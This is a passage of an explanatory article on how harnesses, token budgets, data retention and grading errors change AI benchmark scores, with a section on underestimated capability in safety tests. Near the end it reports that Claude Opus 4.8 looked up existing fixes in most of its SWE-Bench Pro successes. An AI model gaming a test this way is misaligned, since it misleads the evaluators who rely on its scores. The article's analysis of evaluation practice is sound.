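Storing Sol's reasoning on OpenAI's servers and retrieving it with a response ID is fine for the public games, which anyone can download. ARC Prize can't do this with the semi-private games, because it requires a zero-data-retention agreement from every provider it tests. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes such an agreement as a promise not to keep a customer's prompts or the model's responses after processing a request. Under it, OpenAI's API doesn't store responses even if a developer asks it to, so there is nothing to retrieve.

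ARC Prize can still use both settings if its harness stores the history itself, including the encrypted reasoning, and sends it back with each request. Compaction can work the same way, since OpenAI's *Compact a response* allows a developer to supply the history instead of an ID. In principle, the model then has the same information as in OpenAI's July test. This leaves more room for error, though. If the harness loses or omits an encrypted item, the model lacks that information and may score lower, and ARC Prize can't read the items to see what is missing.

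Zero retention may also become harder to obtain. OpenAI says some serious risks show up only across several interactions, while safety systems that keep no data examine each one separately. In August 2026 it previewed Private Safety Processing, a system meant to address this. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that the system would look for misuse across related requests and send OpenAI a narrow safety signal without the underlying text. The data would stay on the customer's own infrastructure, or OpenAI would store it encrypted with keys the customer controls. ARC Prize could probably keep its games secret under either arrangement.

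According to the headline, Anthropic requires data logs. ARC Prize has continued to publish scores for new Claude models, and its policy still requires zero data retention from every provider. Anthropic may have made an exception for ARC Prize, or its requirement may not cover the models ARC Prize tested. If neither is true, Anthropic has copies of games that ARC Prize intends to keep from every company.

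ARC Prize plans a new version of the benchmark about once a year to limit the effect of gradual leaks. In the meantime, it has to trust each company to delete the data. A leak at one company would be worse for comparisons than the same leak at every company, because it could raise that company's later scores in both harnesses.

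## How much do test settings change scores on other benchmarks?

Bigio and Sanders ended their July post by claiming that evaluations rarely measure a model in isolation. They added that OpenAI had been surprised before by a low public score, on a benchmark they didn't name, and had then found that the tester's generic harness dropped the model's reasoning. Measurements on other benchmarks support the claim, but the size of the effect varies widely. A new harness raised one model's score by 36 points on one test and made no detectable difference to the same model's score on another.

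### The same model in different harnesses

The 36-point gain comes from CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether an AI agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. The agent has to install the software, run it and answer questions about the output. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) set out to compare models under equal conditions. Its leaderboard, HAL, ran them on CORE-Bench Hard in a harness named CORE-Agent.

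In late 2025, Nicholas Carlini told the HAL team that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better in Claude Code. The team spent three days checking and confirmed this in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The table shows that article's scores for four Claude models, with Sol's for comparison. Opus 4.1's score in Claude Code comes from HAL's results page, *Claude Code*.

| Model and benchmark | Original harness | New harness | Change in points | Ratio |
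|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ARC-AGI-3 public set | 13.3% | 38.3% | +25 | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, CORE-Bench Hard | 42% | 78% | +36 | 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, CORE-Bench Hard | 44% | 62% | +18 | 1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, CORE-Bench Hard | 33% | 47% | +14 | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, CORE-Bench Hard | 51% | 42% | −9 | 0.8 |

Even the models' ranking depended on the harness. Opus 4.1 scored nine points higher than the newer Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent, but 36 points lower in Claude Code. The HAL team wasn't sure why. Anthropic may have tuned the Claude 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, which would resemble OpenAI's explanation for Sol. Or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, may have hindered a stronger one.

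METR (2026) tried the same combination of Opus 4.5 and Claude Code on its own tasks and found no gain. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. Its usual harness for Opus 4.5 is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. METR resampled its results many times, and Claude Code beat this harness in 50.7% of the samples, close to the 50% expected if the two were equally good. GPT-5 in Codex beat METR's own harness in only 14.5% of the samples. METR also gave Opus 4.5 in Claude Code four times as many tokens, which barely changed the result.

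METR didn't find this very surprising, because people mostly use these products interactively and check on the work as it goes. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, even though METR's tests had no user.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three harnesses on 139 questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 points between its best and worst harness, and GPT-5.5's by only six. Starace had predicted, in a plan published before the tests, that stronger models would depend less on the harness, but the results didn't support this. The 28-point difference excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and counting those runs as failures reduces it to 14. Opus's worst harness also had different web tools from the other two, which may explain part of the difference.

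Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, reports differences between harnesses of up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing bugs in real software. Scores varied much less on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. An open OpenAI model scored between 74% and 80% with different prompts and sampling settings, and Epoch AI saw the same range when it simply repeated the test. It also found that most developers' own GPQA scores are close to the ones it measured. Tests in which a model gives a single answer to each question therefore come fairly close to measuring the model alone, and OpenAI's claim applies mainly to tests in which a model acts over many steps.

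### The same model with a larger budget

Testers also decide how many tokens a model can use before they stop it. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised this limit and kept the harness the same in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. Most of them work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Six models from Anthropic and OpenAI tried each task ten times, and the harness used compaction so they could keep working after filling their context windows. The table compares the new limit with the highest limit that published tests typically use.

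| Benchmark | Typical limit, in tokens | New limit | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

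The gains on the first two tests varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. The gains on the software tests were small partly because the starting limits were already high. AISI's public summary of the research starts from 1 million tokens instead and reports that raising the limit to 10 million improved performance on these tests by about 25%. Faulty tasks may also hold down scores on SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, and extra tokens can't help with a task that has no acceptable solution.

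Higher reasoning effort doesn't always improve accuracy, either. Kapoor and colleagues raised it in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, and accuracy stayed the same or fell in 21.

### Errors that look like harness effects

*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) found that a grading error caused a 13-point gap between two harnesses in HAL's results for TAU-bench Airline, an airline customer-service test. Models had scored lower with a general-purpose harness than with one written for the test. TAU-bench grades a conversation only when it formally ends, and the general harness often closed conversations in a way that didn't count as an ending. The grader therefore checked only 51% of that harness's conversations, and HAL stored the rest as failures. When Liu applied the benchmark's own rule to the ungraded conversations, without rerunning any model,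 the general harness's accuracy rose from 30% to 43% and the gap disappeared. The HAL team confirmed the error.

Grading also affected scores on CORE-Bench. The HAL team found that its automatic grader had rejected correct answers on eight tasks. Correcting these and dropping a ninth task, which nobody could reproduce any more, raised Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code from 78% to 95%. Nobody had noticed the errors when the best agents scored around 20%, because few of those agents got far enough to give an unusual but correct answer.

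Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how much harnesses disturb the ranking of models, using data from HAL and a second collection of benchmarks. They define the reliability of a ranking as

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_\delta^2}$$

where $\sigma_M^2$ is the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between models, and $\sigma_\delta^2$ is variation from anything else that could change their order. A reliability of 1 means that the ranking would survive a change of tasks and harness. For fixed pairs of model and harness, reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99, depending on the benchmark. For the models themselves, it was between 0.15 and 0.84.

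Adding tasks hardly improves reliability. Even with unlimited tasks, $\sigma_\delta^2$ on a single benchmark falls only to $\sigma_{MA}^2/n_a$, where $\sigma_{MA}^2$ measures how much particular models suit particular harnesses and $n_a$ is the number of harnesses. HAL uses two or three harnesses per benchmark, and Hardy and colleagues calculate that unlimited tasks would raise reliability by at most about 0.10. By the same reasoning, ARC Prize couldn't have settled the argument about Sol by adding games, but a second harness did add information. The estimate for TAU-bench Airline needs some caution, because HAL's stored results still count the ungraded conversations as failures, which could be mistaken for a harness effect.

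### Why the gain on ARC-AGI-3 was so large

Sol's gain stands out more as a ratio than in points, largely because Sol started so low. One way to allow for the starting point is to divide the points a model earned by the points it missed. This figure rose about fourfold for Sol, from 0.15 to 0.62, and almost fivefold for Opus 4.5, from 0.72 to 3.5. By this measure, the change of harness on CORE-Bench had the larger effect, though the comparison is rough because the two tests score differently.

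ARC-AGI-3's scoring formula also magnifies improvements. If Sol had finished every level in both runs, its score under a plain ratio of human to model actions would have risen from about 36% to 62%, a factor of 1.7. CORE-Bench, by contrast, gives full marks for a correct answer no matter how many unnecessary steps the agent took.

The low start and the squaring help explain why the score tripled, but not why Sol played better. That was probably due to the length of the games and the lack of instructions. A model that repairs software can reread the bug description at any time, and one that answers a science question has nothing to remember afterwards. A model playing an ARC-AGI-3 game has no instructions to reread and must remember what happened earlier in the game. METR, by contrast, compared two working agents on tasks that came with instructions.

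### Underestimated capability in safety tests

A buyer who relies on a score that is too low may choose the wrong model. In a safety test, the same error could lead a company to release a dangerous model without adequate protection. OpenAI says that measuring capabilities accurately matters for its decisions under the Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. METR, for example, judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk improvement partly because its time horizon, about 2 hours 42 minutes, was in line with the trend. METR also relied on the model having no changes to its design or training that would raise the risk. It had tried Codex in that assessment too, and saw no major improvement over its own harness.

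Evaluators call the work of drawing out everything a model can do "elicitation". In July 2025 AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* called elicitation critical for safety because it helps testers avoid underestimating models. Starace notes that METR treats its published time horizons as reasonable lower bounds. METR spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time tuning harnesses for two of the models in its main study and put less work into the others.

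AISI's test The Last Ones is a simulated cyberattack in 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped every run at 10 million would have concluded that no model could complete the attack.

On AISI's shorter cyber tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the best models' time horizon from about two hours to 14 hours. The time horizon here is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that a model can complete with an 80% success rate. The higher limit also made recent progress look about 60% faster, because newer models got more out of the extra tokens. AISI found that the tokens a task requires grow roughly in proportion to the time a person would need. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the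 longest tasks first, which are often the most important for safety.

AISI now tests frontier models at several token budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks. It is also working on a "minimum informative budget", the point at which extra tokens no longer let a model solve harder tasks. Below that budget, a low score is weak evidence that a model is safe. A success is much stronger evidence of danger, provided an attacker could afford the same setup.

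### When a setup makes a model look too good

A generous setup can also give a model help that it wouldn't have in real use. Cursor, the code-editor company, examined runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro and found that in 63% of its successes the model had looked up the existing fix instead of working one out. When Cursor hid the software's later history and restricted internet access, Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Opus's drop was much smaller than the share of fixes it had looked up, so it could apparently solve most of those tasks without the answer. HAL withdrew results for one TAU-bench harness because the harness's example conversations contained tasks from the test.

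Extra attempts can inflate a score too. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit repeated answers and gave credit if any was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, this added 9.3 points when the model got no feedback and 25.2 when it learned whether each answer was right. Someone who asks a hard medical or legal question usually can't provide that feedback, but an attacker often can, because they can see whether a break-in worked. The same setup may therefore overstate a model's value to an ordinary user and still be realistic for a safety test.

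Even without giving a model extra help, a developer can raise its score by trying many setups and publishing the best result. If 20 equally good setups are each run once, and the standard deviation of a single run is 1.5 points, the best score will be about 2.8 points too high on average because of luck. With the four-point standard deviation of Sol's repeated runs on ARC-AGI-3, it would be about 7.5 points too high. That is less than a third of OpenAI's 25-point gain, but more than the gap between many neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

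A high score may also not reflect what users want. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of software used in SWE-bench Verified to review AI-written changes that had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers would have refused to merge many of these changes.

### What a published score should state

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* is a good model, because it documents nearly everything a reader would need to interpret the scores. A useful report of a score covers the following:

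- The model, its reasoning effort and the service that ran it. Epoch AI found one service that never received the effort setting for an open OpenAI model, so "low", "medium" and "high" all performed the same.
- The harness, with its version, prompt and tools, and what it keeps of the history. When Epoch AI upgraded its harness, environments and token limits in February 2026, scores rose significantly. It gave the test a new version number and removed older results from its default chart.
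- The tasks. Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks because the other 16 don't work reliably on its computers. It calculates that this could change a score by at most 3.2 points.
- The limits on tokens, time and actions. Ideally, the report also shows how the score changes with the limit.
- The number of runs and how much they differed. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that a score from a single run can vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on which run a tester picks.
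- The number of attempts per task, and any feedback between them. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency*, point out that a higher score may come from better reasoning or just from more chances to search.
- The share of attempts that the grader actually checked, and the grader's version. Liu recommends both.
- The cost. In ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*, from June 2025, the foundation wrote that "naked accuracy scores are marketing, not science". On ARC-AGI-1, an early version of OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7% at $200 per task, while the released version scored 60.8% at 50 cents.
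- The number of setups the tester tried before choosing this one.

Much of a score's test setup can be given in one sentence. For example, AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an 80% chance of completing a cyber task that takes an expert 16 minutes, and specifies that this holds for its own setup, a limit of 2.5 million tokens and tasks similar to those in its suite. A similar sentence for Sol would be that it scored 38.3% on the 25 public games at max effort, in OpenAI's harness, with retained reasoning, compaction and a window of 175,000 tokens. The sentence would also need the prompt, the limit on actions, the number of runs and the cost, none of which OpenAI published.
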